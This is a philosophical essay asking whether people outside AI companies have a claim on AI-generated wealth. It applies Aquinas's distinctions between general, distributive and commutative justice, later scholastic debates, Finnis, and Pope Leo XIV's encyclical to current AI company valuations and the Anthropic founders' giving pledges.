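# Who owes what to whom when the wealth from advanced AI is shared

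## The wealth at stake and the meaning of a claim

Advanced AI has made a small number of companies, and the people who own shares in them, very rich. A pope, members of the US Congress, AI companies and philosophers have proposed sharing that wealth, variously with citizens, workers, authors or everyone alive. Some of them say only that sharing would be good, while others say that people who own no part of the companies have a right to some of the money. A right of that kind requires a person or institution that owes the share, so the question is whether anyone besides the owners has such a right and, if so, who owes them.

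### How much wealth there is, and who holds it

Market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, gives the largest figures. In early December 2026, according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*, Alphabet (Google's parent company) was worth $3.46 trillion, the chipmaker Nvidia $3.35 trillion, Microsoft $3.34 trillion and Amazon $2.75 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November, at $83 each. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion, which probably includes shares that employees and lenders have yet to receive. The shares already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion. By 4 December the share price was 45% higher, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing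 debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a private company. It was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

Profit, which is what a company has left after its costs, is much smaller. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October and returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Those figures may change, because Nvidia has delayed its full quarterly filing over weaknesses in its internal controls. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its third quarter but still made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's operating loss for its latest quarter was $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When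 It Desperately Needs Growth*).

A tax on profit would raise a good deal from Nvidia this year and nothing from OpenAI. A levy paid in shares would collect from both companies, but shares can lose value fast. Nvidia was worth $5.58 trillion on 1 October, according to finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (2026), so it lost two fifths of its market value in about two months, even while reporting yearly profit growth of roughly 100%. The British magazine Prospect, writing before Anthropic's listing, doubted that there was much of a boom to share. Nvidia invests in AI companies that spend the money on Nvidia's chips, so some of the apparent growth may be the same money counted again. Anthropic's customer growth is evidence against part of that doubt. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in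 at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year before. OpenAI's losses do nothing to reduce the doubt. For comparison, Prospect reports that US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Nvidia's profit would be about 2% of that if every quarter matched the latest one.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both without votes, and Lichtenberg puts their joint paper gain at roughly $260 billion. Anthropic's seven founders hold about $20 billion each, though little of that is cash so far. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon and Google have shareholders of their own, and share ownership in the US is very unequal. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026), which draws on Federal Reserve data for the second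 quarter of 2026, reports that the wealthiest tenth of US households own 88% of household holdings of shares and mutual funds, and the bottom half own 0.6%, excluding pensions and retirement accounts. Including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share to about 82%.

### Three ways of not paying Ann

What it would take for someone outside this circle to have a right to a share is easier to see with a small sum.

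Suppose Carol promises Ann $100. Carol now has a duty to pay, whether or not she still wants to, and Ann has a claim to the money. A claim is a right that corresponds to another party's duty, so a party that fails in its duty wrongs the holder of the claim. Ann can ask for the money and complain if Carol doesn't pay. She can also release Carol from the duty.

Now suppose Carol instead promises Ben that she will pay Ann $100. Ben now holds the claim, and he is the one who can release Carol from her promise. Ann is a beneficiary, a person whom somebody means to benefit, whether or not she can demand anything. If Carol pays nothing, she wrongs Ben, even though Ann ends up $100 short. Many legal systems allow Carol and Ben to give Ann a right to sue as well. If they do, Ann has a claim because they chose to give her one, not because she was due to receive the money.

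In the third case, Carol privately resolves to give $100 to charity this year. Ann could use the money, as could many other people. By the end of December Carol has given nothing, but she has wronged nobody in particular, because the resolution was her own affair and she may drop it. She may well still have a duty to give, since most moral traditions hold that people with money to spare must do something for people in need, and she would fail in that duty if she never gave anything to anyone. This is an imperfect duty, which means that it is binding but leaves her some choice over whom to help, how and when. Ann can therefore truthfully say that Carol ought to give, but not that Carol ought to give to her.

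Philosophers dispute how much choice a general duty to help leaves over whom to help and when. If Ann is drowning and Carol is the only person on the bank, Carol has no such choice, and many would say that Ann then has a claim to be rescued. Someone could argue in the same way that a general duty to share AI wealth gives a particular poor person a claim to a share. This case is harder to make because global poverty involves a great many possible helpers and people in need, rather than one of each.

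A person can also have a claim without being able to win a lawsuit over it. Courts often refuse to enforce a casual promise of a gift. Ann's claim against Carol in the first case may therefore be only a moral one, but Carol still wrongs her by not paying.

### General, distributive and commutative justice

A promise can create a claim, but Nvidia never promised the public a share of its profits. If outsiders have a claim on AI wealth, in most cases it must have another source. The scholastics, the philosophers and theologians of the medieval universities, had a useful way of sorting debts, by whether each party is the community as a whole or one of its members. The *Treatise on Justice*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, explains this division.

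General justice, also called legal justice, is the virtue by which members of a community direct their actions toward its common good. Distributive justice is fairness in dividing common goods proportionately among the members, and it is the responsibility of whoever is in charge of those goods. Commutative justice is fairness between one party and another in exchange, payment and compensation for loss.

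| Kind of justice | Who owes | To whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | A member | The community | A resident pays a tax that keeps the town's flood defences standing |
| Distributive | The community, through whoever divides its goods | Its members | A council lets the flats it owns to applicants in order of need |
| Commutative | One party | Another party | A buyer pays the seller; a thief gives back the bicycle |

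A claim on AI wealth would rest on different facts in each row. To argue from general justice that a billionaire must contribute, one has to show that the billionaire belongs to the community and that its common good calls for the contribution. The billionaire then owes the contribution to the community, so no single citizen can claim a portion.

An argument from distributive justice requires a common stock, meaning goods that belong to a community but have not yet been assigned to any of its members. It also requires a distributor, someone with authority over the stock and a duty to divide it. A large part of the dispute is whether any AI wealth is common stock before a government taxes it. People who say that the companies built their models out of humanity's shared writing are in effect saying that some of it is. The owners can reply that everything in a company's accounts already belongs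 to somebody.

Under commutative justice, the claimant has to point to a transaction or a taking. For example, an author might say that an AI company used her book and did not pay her. The natural remedy is restitution, which means giving back what one took or withheld from its owner, or its value. This is the hardest argument to prove, because the claimant has to show that a particular person suffered a particular loss. It also gives the strongest result, because a successful claimant can name both the debtor and the amount.

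The same money can fall under two of the rows. A shareholder who pays tax on a gain is a member giving the community its due. The revenue then belongs to the community, and how the government divides it is a matter of distributive justice. A citizen may therefore have a good claim against the treasury even with no claim against the shareholder.

### The modern sense of "distributive justice"

Most people today use "distributive justice" in a wider sense than the scholastics did. In political philosophy, above all since John Rawls, it usually means the fairness of how holdings are distributed across a whole society under its rules of property, tax and inheritance. In this sense, one can ask directly whether the 88% and the 0.6% are just. The scholastics asked whether a distributor had fairly divided something held in common, but most of the shares behind those percentages were never held in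 common. People bought them, inherited them or received them as pay.

Robert Nozick, Rawls's best-known critic, objected that the word "distribution" is misleading. It suggests that somebody hands things out, when in a market economy millions of people make separate exchanges and nobody hands out the total. This objection does not apply to the scholastic sense, which covers only cases where there is a distributor. Rawls's defenders reply that legislatures write the rules for all those exchanges and could write different ones, so the resulting pattern is partly their doing.

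That seems right, and it makes lawmakers answerable for the rules. But it does not make Alphabet the debtor of any particular household, and a person can think the American pattern of holdings deeply unjust without knowing who should pay to correct it. The narrower sense works better for deciding who owes what to whom, but it gives no grounds for objecting to a very unequal society in which nobody ever mishandled a common stock, cheated anyone or shirked a contribution.

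### Four questions for any proposal

Whether a proposal gives anybody a claim, or only makes them a beneficiary, comes out in the answers to four questions.

1. What is the pool? It might be profit, shares, tax revenue or a sum that a court has awarded, and it might belong to the owners or to a community.
2. Who distributes it?
3. Who may demand a share?
4. What remedy is there if the share does not come?

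An ordinary dividend shows what a full set of answers looks like. Nvidia will pay its shareholders 25 cents a share on 23 December 2026, Xinhua reports. The pool is the cash for that payment, about $6 billion on some 24 billion shares. The board of directors distributes it in proportion to the shares each person holds. Only people on the shareholder register on 2 December may claim a payment. An unpaid shareholder can sue, because American company law generally treats a dividend as a debt once the board has declared it. Before the declaration, shareholders can demand nothing, however large the profit.

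The answers are very different for the Anthropic founders' giving pledges. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal holdings in the company to philanthropic causes. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their combined holdings at roughly $142 billion, so the pool would be about $114 billion, or nearly twenty times the Nvidia dividend. Each founder is the distributor of his or her own part and picks the causes. But the company's own filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding, which settles the fourth question, at least in court. The third is a little more open. If the founders gave their word to one another, each of them is in Ben's position and could reproach the others for keeping the money. A malaria charity that hoped for a grant is in the position Ann was in that December, when Carol's year ran out.

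## What a distributor owes and what a member may demand

A malaria charity can demand nothing from Anthropic's founders, since the money is theirs until they give it away. Someone who applies to a council for a flat has a stronger claim, because the flats belong to the town and the council's job is to allocate them by need. If the council gives the mayor's nephew the flat she should have had, it treats her unfairly, but it is hard to say what she has lost, because she never had a flat. A seller whose customer doesn't pay has lost something that was already his. If the applicant's complaint is as strong as the seller's, the members of a community can demand their shares of its wealth as debts. If it is weaker, they may only be able to criticise the people who divide it.

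Thomas Aquinas dealt with this problem in the *Summa Theologiae*, a survey of theology he wrote in the 1260s and 1270s. The English translation, *The Summa Theologica* (1947), keeps the form of a medieval classroom debate. Each question has several articles, and each article begins with objections to the view Aquinas defends, then gives his own answer, then replies to the objections. Much of what he says about distributors and members is in the replies.

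### What a member owes

In question 58 of the *Treatise on Justice*, Aquinas starts with the member of a community. An act of any virtue can serve the community as well as the person who performs it. A soldier who stays at his post is brave, and if he stays to keep the city safe, he is also acting from general justice. Aquinas compares general justice with charity, the love of God, which can direct the acts of every other virtue towards God without replacing those virtues. The vice opposed to general justice is contempt for the common good.

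In Aquinas's view, rulers need general justice most because they have to coordinate what everyone else contributes. *The Species of Justice According to St. Thomas Aquinas* (Gutschke, 2024), a conference paper that defends the traditional reading of these questions, explains that law picks some of the many ways of serving the common good and makes them definite. So general justice gives a rich taxpayer a reason to contribute, but the tax code has to set the rate.

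Paying that rate may not be enough. Aquinas also praises *epikeia*, the virtue of acting on the lawgiver's intention where the letter of the law falls short. A company that moved its profits abroad through a gap the legislature had overlooked would obey the letter of the tax law, but on this view it could still owe something.

### Goods that are "in a way" one's own

In Question 61, Aquinas discusses what the community owes its members. He considers each private person a part of the community, so he describes commutative justice as governing relations between one person and another, and distributive justice as governing the community's relation to each person.

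The second objection Aquinas considers in the first article is a good one, and people who doubt that the public has any right to AI wealth could use it. The objection is that justice means giving people what is theirs, but a share of common goods belonged to the community, not to the person who receives it. On this view, distributing common goods may be kind or sensible, but it is not a matter of justice. Aquinas replies that part and whole are "somewhat the same", so whatever belongs to the whole also belongs somewhat to the part. When a community divides its goods, each member therefore receives "that which, in a way, is his own".

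The words "in a way" are a real qualification. Aquinas says in his third reply that only those with authority over common goods may distribute them, so a member may not simply take her share. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) concluded that a citizen who takes common goods for himself is a thief and has to give them back, because the republic owns its goods just as citizens own theirs (quoted in Contreras Aguirre 2020, *Restitution and Corrective Justice in the Aristotelian Scholastic Tradition*).

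Even so, the member has some claim to the flats, though it falls short of ownership. If they were not hers in any way, the council could let one to the mayor's nephew as freely as a private landlord could, and she would have no grounds for complaint. Aquinas adds, in his fifth reply, that common property is due to a person in one way and personal property in another, but he doesn't say there whether one is weaker. He gives members a modest part in distribution, writing that they share in the virtue by being content with a just division. This doesn't rule out complaining about an unfair one.

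Aquinas also considers whether distributing goods does harm. The first objection is that a community that divides up its goods will run out of them, and that, as Cicero thought, a person who receives becomes worse and readier to expect more. Opponents of public dividends could make either complaint now. Aquinas answers that distributors should be moderate. On his view, then, these complaints are reasons to distribute less, but they don't show that the members have no share.

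### Ratios, favouritism and pay

Members should receive shares in geometrical proportion, which means the ratio between their shares should match the ratio between how much they count. Aquinas gives the example that 6 is to 4 as 3 is to 2. In each pair the first number is one and a half times the second, although the difference is 2 in one pair and 1 in the other. So if one member counts for one and a half times as much as another, they should get 6 and 4 from a stock of 10, and 3 and 2 from a stock of 5. If everyone counts the same, the shares are equal.

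Exchange and repayment follow arithmetical equality instead. If two people have 5 each and one takes 1 from the other, they end up with 6 and 4. The taker owes the 1 back, whichever of them is richer or more deserving. Rank matters only if it changes the size of the injury, as Aquinas thought it did when somebody struck a prince.

Aquinas gives little help in choosing the ratio. He says that members with more prominent positions in the community should receive more, and that communities measure prominence differently: aristocracies by virtue, oligarchies by wealth, democracies by liberty. A legislature can't tell from this whether to divide an AI fund by need, by age or equally. John Finnis, the Oxford legal philosopher who did much to revive this tradition, puts need first, up to a basic level for everyone. After that he considers people's roles, abilities and contributions, and the risks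 they knowingly took.

A distributor can depart from the right ratio, whatever it is, for bad reasons. Aquinas devotes question 63 to this vice, favouritism, which means giving someone more or less than is due because of who he is. One of his examples, which the *Treatise on Justice* also picks out, is the award of a professorship. An elector shows favouritism if he chooses a man for his wealth or because they are cousins, rather than for his learning. Favouritism requires goods held in common. A woman who gives her own house to her nephew may be unkind to her nieces, but she isn't misusing anything she held for them.

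Shares can be distributed in proportion to what each person contributes to the community, but Aquinas writes in the fourth article that payment for service to the community belongs to commutative justice. A distributed share is measured against what others receive, whereas pay is measured against what the person did.

Suppose a town hires an engineer to repair its sea wall for 2,000. It owes her 2,000 whether its treasury is full or nearly empty, and even if her neighbours need the money more. Now suppose the town divides a surplus between two volunteers in proportion to their years of service, with twenty years for the first and ten for the second. They get 600 and 300 from a surplus of 900, but only 60 and 30 from a surplus of 90. The first volunteer can't object that 60 is poor pay for twenty years, because the money is a share of the surplus rather than payment for the work.

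One common argument for sharing AI wealth holds that everyone should have some because everyone helped to produce it. This conflates a demand for pay with a claim about how to distribute common wealth. A demand for pay requires a debt to each person that matches what he or she supplied, so a prolific author would presumably get far more than someone who never published a line. A claim about distribution can use a rougher measure, even equal shares, but somebody must first show that the wealth is held in common.

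### Whether an unfair share leaves a debt

In question 62, *Restitution*, Aquinas argues that when a distributor gives a member less than he ought to have, making up the shortfall is a matter of commutative justice. He holds that restitution belongs to commutative justice because it puts someone back in possession of a thing that belongs to him. An objector says it should belong just as much to distributive justice, since people can also lose out in a distribution. Aquinas accepts that they can, but replies that a distributor who makes up the shortfall is comparing thing with thing, because the member must receive the amount he was short.

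If a member's proper share is 60 and the distributor gives him 45, the distributor owes him the missing 15 as an ordinary debt, even though the 60 was calculated from a ratio. This gives members a strong claim, but it assumes that there was a definite amount the member should have had.

Aquinas says more about indefinite cases in the next article, on people who prevent someone else from getting a benefit. A person who does this justly, for example by steering a post to a worthier candidate for the good of the Church, owes nothing. If he acts out of hatred, before anyone has decided who will get the benefit, he owes some compensation but not the full value, since the victim didn't have it yet and might have missed it for many other reasons. If the victim has already been chosen and the person unjustly gets the decision revoked, Aquinas treats this as equivalent to taking something the victim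 already has, so the person owes the full equivalent, as far as he is able to pay.

The fourth article applies the same thought to crops. Someone who destroys a house owes its full value, but someone who digs up newly sown seed owes the farmer only part of the value of the harvest, because the farmer was only "on the way to having" it.

All these people are meddlers or vandals, but it seems natural to extend the reasoning to distributors. The council applicant then has a modest claim while the council is still choosing, and a full one once it has written to say the flat is hers. English courts take a roughly similar approach. A judge who finds that a council broke its own housing rules will usually quash the decision and tell the council to decide again rather than award the applicant the flat.

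Later Catholic moral theology had a rule that sounds less generous. According to Catholic Online's *Restitution*, an encyclopedia article on the doctrine of the manuals that guided priests in the confessional, only a violation of commutative justice creates a duty of restitution. A person who fails in charity or obedience should repent, but he doesn't have to perform the omitted act later, because the need for it has passed. The two grounds for restitution are holding something that belongs to another and unjustly damaging another's property or reputation.

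This rule is compatible with Aquinas's reply, since he also counts the repayment as commutative, but it is unclear which shortfalls qualify. The manuals require that the thing belong to the victim in strict justice, and a share that is only "in a way" the member's own may not meet that test. In the article's example, someone who puts a new patented machine on the market and causes losses to others has exercised his own right and owes them nothing. By that rule, a translator who loses customers to a language model has no claim to restitution for that loss. She would have a separate complaint if the company took her translations to build the model.

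The Spanish theologians of the sixteenth century disagreed about whether restitution applies to distributive justice. Contreras Aguirre reports that most of them, including Francisco de Vitoria and Domingo de Soto, repeated Aquinas's view that it belongs to commutative justice alone. Two Dominicans, Mancio de Corpus Christi and Domingo Báñez, extended it to distributive justice, reasoning that restitution in a sense makes things equal and that every act of justice aims at equality. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Political Morality of the Late Scholastics* also mentions a widespread opinion that the best candidate for an office has a right to the electors' votes. If so, an elector who votes for his cousin over a better candidate wrongs that candidate personally, even before anyone has awarded the post.

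But people may hold a kind of right that they cannot enforce. Suárez departed from both Aristotle and Aquinas on justice, as Schwartz (2011) notes in *Suárez on distributive justice*. He and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645) both held that distributive justice governs only "imperfect" rights, but they disagreed about what "imperfect" meant, according to *Francisco Suárez and Hugo Grotius on distributive justice and imperfect rights* (2020). Suárez's use of the word therefore doesn't settle what he thought a short-changed citizen could demand.

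Grotius's usage is clearer. For him and for the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, a right is perfect if a court can enforce it and imperfect if not, as Essential Scholars' *Essential Natural Law* (2023) explains. Grotius also renamed corrective justice "expletive" and distributive justice "attributive", a change that *«Iustitia et ius naturale» in «De iure belli ac pacis»* (2021) examines. On this scheme the council applicant is worthy of the flat, but she can't sue for it. The 2020 article on Suárez and Grotius argues that Grotius's innovations inspired later writers to class distributive justice with charity and generosity.

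Aquinas's view seems stronger where the share is definite. If the rules give a member 60 and the distributor hands over 45, her claim seems no weaker than a seller's just because the money was once held in common. Where the rules leave room for judgement, Grotius is closer to the truth. An applicant for a flat who is one of several with similar needs can demand an honest decision, but not the flat itself. How strict the right is would then depend less on the kind of justice than on how precisely someone has fixed the share.

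### A bankruptcy in numbers

Gutschke uses the example of a bankruptcy to show how that happens, borrowing it from the French Dominican Paul-Dominique Dognin. In 1955, Dognin described distributive and commutative justice as two techniques that the same person applies, one after the other, to the same goods.

Suppose a failed bank owes its three creditors 600, 300 and 100, and has 500 left. Before the failure, each creditor could demand everything he was owed, regardless of what the others were owed. Now the bank can't pay them all in full, so the liquidator has to act as a distributor and needs a ratio for dividing the 500. The usual ratio follows the size of the debts, 6 to 3 to 1. The creditors then get 300, 150 and 50, which is half of what each was owed.

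The liquidator could instead pay every creditor the same amount, or make every creditor bear the same loss, in either case up to the amount that creditor is owed.

| Rule | Creditor with a debt of 600 | Creditor with a debt of 300 | Creditor with a debt of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the debt | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Equal payments, up to the debt | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Equal losses, up to the debt | 400 | 100 | 0 |

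The largest creditor gets 200, 300 or 400 depending on the rule. Until there is a rule, he can't demand a particular sum, only that the liquidator adopt a defensible rule and apply it to everybody. Once the law has settled on payment in proportion to debt, he can demand 300. The liquidator then no longer has to compare creditors. He only has to pay this creditor a fixed sum, which is an act of commutative justice.

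If a liquidator favours one creditor, anyone can now calculate what the others are owed. Suppose the largest creditor is the liquidator's friend and gets 360 instead of 300. The other two split the remaining 140 in the ratio 3 to 1, receiving 105 and 35 instead of 150 and 50. Their shortfalls of 45 and 15 add up to the friend's extra 60. By Aquinas's reply about unfair distributions, each can demand exactly the shortfall. In the *Treatise on Justice*, Aquinas also extends the duty of restitution to anyone whose help was effective in an unjust taking, so both the liquidator and the friend would be liable for the money.

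These creditors were owed debts that determined the ratio for dividing the money, but citizens with an interest in a public fund are owed no such debts. A legislature has to set their ratio, perhaps by giving every resident one equal share. Until it does, they are in the same position as the creditors before there was a rule. After that, their shares are just as definite as the creditors'. If the law orders the payment of $500 million in equal shares to a million residents, each can demand $500.

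### Cajetan's scheme and Finnis's objections

Dognin's distributor is a bank rather than a king, which raises the question of who can be a distributor. The traditional answer comes from Cardinal Cajetan, who published a commentary on this part of the *Summa* in 1518. Aquinas had first divided justice into general and particular, then divided particular justice into distributive and commutative. Cajetan set general, distributive and commutative justice side by side. He argued that in any whole, general (or legal) justice directs the relations of the parts to the whole, distributive justice those of the whole to the parts, and commutative justice those of the parts to one another.

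Finnis thinks this tidy scheme distorted all three. Gutschke sets out his objections and answers them. One objection is that the line between whole and part is too elusive to support the scheme, because a person who protects each member's rights thereby serves the group. Gutschke replies, following Aquinas, that the common good differs in kind from the good of one person and isn't merely the good of many. A city is an ordered whole that makes a complete human life possible, and acting for that order is different from helping a neighbour.

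Finnis also complains that Cajetan's scheme reduces legal justice, which for Aquinas underlies every other duty of justice, to a citizen's allegiance to the state and its laws. Gutschke denies that aiming at the political community makes legal justice narrow. He argues that the community's good is the greatest natural good in the moral order, so a virtue that aims at it can direct all the other virtues.

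The dispute about who counts as a distributor matters more for AI wealth. According to Finnis, Aquinas held that anyone in charge of common stock has a distributor's duties, and that any owner of property may be in charge of some, since the goods of the earth are for the benefit of all. Finnis denies that Aquinas saw distributive justice as what a community as a whole owes its members. On that view, only someone acting for the whole community can owe it, which in practice means the state.

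Finnis argues that owners have the first use of what they own, but that they hold anything beyond a reasonable measure for themselves and their dependants for the common benefit, much as a trustee would. They can meet this duty by investing in the production of more goods, creating jobs, or giving to hospitals, schools and the poor. In his view, a state that taxes them to pay for welfare may do no more than "crystallize and enforce duties that the property-holder already had". The Mises Institute's *Finnis on a Problem for Property Rights* quotes this line in order to dispute it.

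Gutschke grants that private people can be distributors. In his third reply, Aquinas allows a private person to divide common goods among the members of a family. But Gutschke puts rulers first, because they have the care of the whole community. Private people distribute only within smaller communities whose goods they have authority over. Gutschke also denies that an owner has an absolute right to decide what to do with his property, but says the ruler limits that right.

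Finnis's last objection is that the state also has duties of commutative justice, for instance when it punishes. Gutschke answers that a judge who takes from one person and gives to another is restoring the right proportion between them, so even this act is distributive in form. The answer has support in question 63, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because Aquinas says plainly that a community that pays someone for his services acts under commutative justice. A community can therefore be an ordinary debtor, which Cajetan's scheme, taken strictly, doesn't allow.

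On the question of who distributes, the text gives both men some support. Its remark about families refutes anyone who would confine distribution to the state. But the head of a household divides the household's goods among its members, and it doesn't follow that a factory owner holds his surplus as the common stock of the public. Finnis needs a further premise about what property is for to reach that conclusion, and the Mises Institute article criticizes him on this point. Finnis stresses that natural resources came into the world without owners. The article replies that followers of John Locke start from the same fact and conclude that people may acquire such resources for themselves, so the fact alone gives owners no duty to share.

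The criticism is fair, but it doesn't address Finnis's other argument. He holds that private ownership is just because owners look after things better and produce more, but only as long as everyone else receives a due share of the gains. Someone who thinks people are entitled to whatever they make or buy, whether or not it benefits others, will reject that argument too. The underlying disagreement is about property, and Aquinas's classification of justice can't resolve it.

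Wright (2000) makes a different objection in *The Principles of Justice*. He argues that Finnis took over a confusion from Aquinas, traceable to Aristotle's loose terminology, and so fails to separate general from particular justice, or distributive justice from what Wright calls interactive justice (roughly, commutative justice). The objection has some force here. A rich owner who keeps his surplus might be failing the community, dividing a common stock badly, or withholding something from a particular poor person. Each wrong gives a different party the right to complain, and Finnis's account doesn't always make clear which wrong he means.

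Some evidence also counts against his claim that after Cajetan nobody in the tradition could even conceive of asking whether private owners have redistributive duties. *Domingo de Soto on Justice to the Poor* (Blank 2015) reports that Diego de Covarruvias, a Spanish jurist of the generation after Cajetan, held that a magistrate could force someone to distribute to the poor what he owed them in justice. Covarruvias described this as justice with respect to the common good, so a follower of Cajetan could still class it as legal justice. But the debtor was a private person, and the poor were to get the money.

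### A rich AI company on each reading

Imagine an AI company that has $10 billion more than it needs to run and expand its business. On Gutschke's reading, the company owns the money but owes the community a contribution under general justice, and the legislature decides how much. If the legislature takes $3 billion in tax, any complaint about how that money is divided should be made against the state. If the company then gives away another billion, it may choose the recipients. Aquinas classes a free gift as an act of liberality, not of justice.

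On Finnis's reading, the company is a distributor before any tax law exists. Much of the $10 billion is already common wealth as a matter of justice, even if the accounts record it as the company's own. If the company hoards that money, it does wrong even in a country that does not tax it. The $3 billion in tax takes only what the company was not free to keep for itself. And if the company spends a billion on its founders' favourite causes while ignoring more urgent ones, it is at least arguable that it is guilty of favouritism, as a council would be.

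For the most part, Finnis's reading does not give citizens a claim against the company. He leaves owners to choose among investing, hiring and giving, so a company that put the whole $10 billion into productive new factories might have done its duty without paying any citizen. He gives no ratio and no list of recipients. By the standard that Aquinas applies to the farmer and his seed, a particular citizen is hardly even on the way to having a particular sum. The company's duty therefore remains imperfect until a law, or a commitment by the company, fixes the shares.

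The two readings also differ about foreigners. Gutschke ties general justice to the good of the political community, which for an American company is presumably the United States. A farmer in Kenya is not a member of that community, so on this reading the company owes her country nothing under general justice. Finnis objects to limiting general justice to the state and would include every community to which a person is related, which could include a worldwide one. But the farmer would still need someone with the authority to set her share, and neither the American government nor the company's board counts her as a member.

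## Pope Leo XIV on AI and goods meant for everyone

The Kenyan farmer does better under Catholic social teaching, the writings of popes and church councils on economic life. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, Pope Leo XIV holds that every person has "an inherent right" to use the earth's goods, and he counts patents, algorithms and data among the goods that exist for everyone. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers, and published it ten days later. Gardels reports in *Pope Leo* that he introduced it alongside Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders. If Leo is right, people who own no part of an AI company may still have some right to what it makes, though it is harder to say who has to give it to them.

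### From soil to software

The universal destination of goods is the Catholic teaching that God gave the world's goods to everyone and that private property is subordinate to this purpose. In paragraph 65, Leo XIV applies it to soil, water, air and natural resources, and he includes future people among those with a right to use them. He then extends it to immaterial and cultural goods. In paragraph 66, he upholds a right to private property but treats ownership as a way of looking after goods so that they serve the common good.

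In paragraph 67, Leo objects when a few people hold patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data "without adequate forms of sharing and access". It seems that a few people may hold these if they share them, but he doesn't say how much sharing would be adequate.

An algorithm is easier to share than a field because any number of people can use copies of it without taking it from its owner, although running a large model takes expensive computers. But unlike land, an algorithm has to be made by someone, so the case for treating it as a common good is weaker. Leo's main reason for doing so is that the wealth of nations now depends on knowledge and technology. He has a better reason for sharing data. In paragraph 108 he argues that data come from many contributors, so private owners shouldn't have sole control of them, and he suggests managing them as a common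 or shared good. That comes close to calling data a common stock, but it doesn't follow that the profits companies make with the data are common stock too.

Leo writes more about access than about money. In paragraph 109 he takes the universal destination of goods to require universal access to the technologies and to the education people need to use them. In paragraph 161 he adds access to care, tools and opportunities. He also wants tax systems that take more from people with greater resources, and in paragraph 153 he calls for "progressive redistribution". But in paragraph 149 he treats financial help for the poor as an emergency measure, because the aim is for people to live by their own work. Even a generous AI dividend would be hard to reconcile with that aim if it permanently replaced wages.

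Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, thinks the encyclical supports universal basic capital, a policy of giving everyone a stake in the assets that produce wealth. He points out that Leo wants growth to include the poor from the outset and denies that justice begins only after the economy has produced its wealth. Giving everyone shares would fit both points, but better schools or cheap access to models would fit them equally well. The passages Gardels quotes mention taxation, social protection and industrial policy, but not shares. His institute had argued for wider ownership of capital at a Vatican academy the previous October, which may have influenced his reading.

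### Duties with and without a debtor

The table sets out whom Leo names when he writes about sharing.

| Paragraphs | Subject | Who has the duty | Who has the right or gets the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | The common good | The state | Everyone, with particular care for the most vulnerable |
| 65–67 | Use of natural goods, patents, algorithms and data | Nobody in particular | Every person |
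| 71–72 | Control of platforms and data | States and transnational institutions, which must ensure fair rules | Local communities, schools, universities and associations, which should have a voice |
| 77–80 | Social justice | The social, economic and political order | Everyone, starting with the poor and excluded |
| 161–164 | Benefits of innovation | Politics, through taxes, social protection and industrial policy | Everyone, especially the most vulnerable countries and people |
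| 173, 179 | Hidden labour behind AI | Companies and investors | Data labellers, content moderators and miners |
| 178 | Health data | Nobody in particular | The people whom the data describe |

Leo XIV states the broadest right in paragraphs 65 to 67, but he doesn't say who owes it. The state has the clearest duties. A citizen whose government did nothing could fairly accuse it of failing in distributive justice, but she couldn't work out how much it owed her, because Leo XIV gives no tax rate or ratio for dividing the money.

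Under the principle of subsidiarity, higher authorities should not take over what families, local communities and associations can do for themselves. Earlier popes applied this principle mainly to the state. In his paragraphs on subsidiarity, Leo argues that large technology companies are the highest level in the digital world because they set the terms on which everyone else takes part. He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and "avenues for recourse". Such recourse would let someone challenge an algorithm that refused her a loan, but it wouldn't give her any of the lender's profits.

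The debtor is hardest to identify in the case of social justice. Leo writes in paragraph 79 that injustice comes from economic and cultural systems that produce inequality "almost automatically", as well as from the bad choices of individuals. If no individual has chosen badly, it is hard to see who owes the poor anything, except perhaps those with the power to change the system. Within a country, these are its lawmakers. Globally, Leo can only invite people to think of more effective international institutions and to cooperate on common strategies for poor countries. So the Kenyan farmer has a right, but there is not yet an institution that could say what it entitles her to.

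Leo comes nearest to naming a private debtor when he writes about the people who label data and moderate content for very low pay. An underpaid worker has an employer and a wage, so her complaint falls under commutative justice. Leo also applies the teaching to the Church, writing in paragraph 89 that it needs to share its resources so that nobody in it is in need.

### Private holding and common use

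The idea that property can be private and still be for everyone goes back to Aquinas, who discusses it in question 66 of the same part of the *Summa*. He separates the power "to procure and dispense" things from the use of them. People may hold that power privately because they take more trouble over what is their own than over what belongs to everybody, because there is less confusion when each person looks after particular things, and because they quarrel less when each has his own share. In using his possessions, though, an owner should treat them as common, meaning that he readily shares them with people in need.

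Aquinas adds that the division of the world's goods among owners comes from human agreement rather than natural law. Natural law doesn't forbid the division, so private ownership is something human reason has added to it.

Basil, a fourth-century bishop, likened the rich to people who arrive early at the theatre and keep everyone else out. Aquinas replies that arriving early is not wrong, and that the rich man sins only if he shuts others out indiscriminately. By the same reasoning, an AI company does nothing wrong by making a discovery first, as long as it lets others share in using it.

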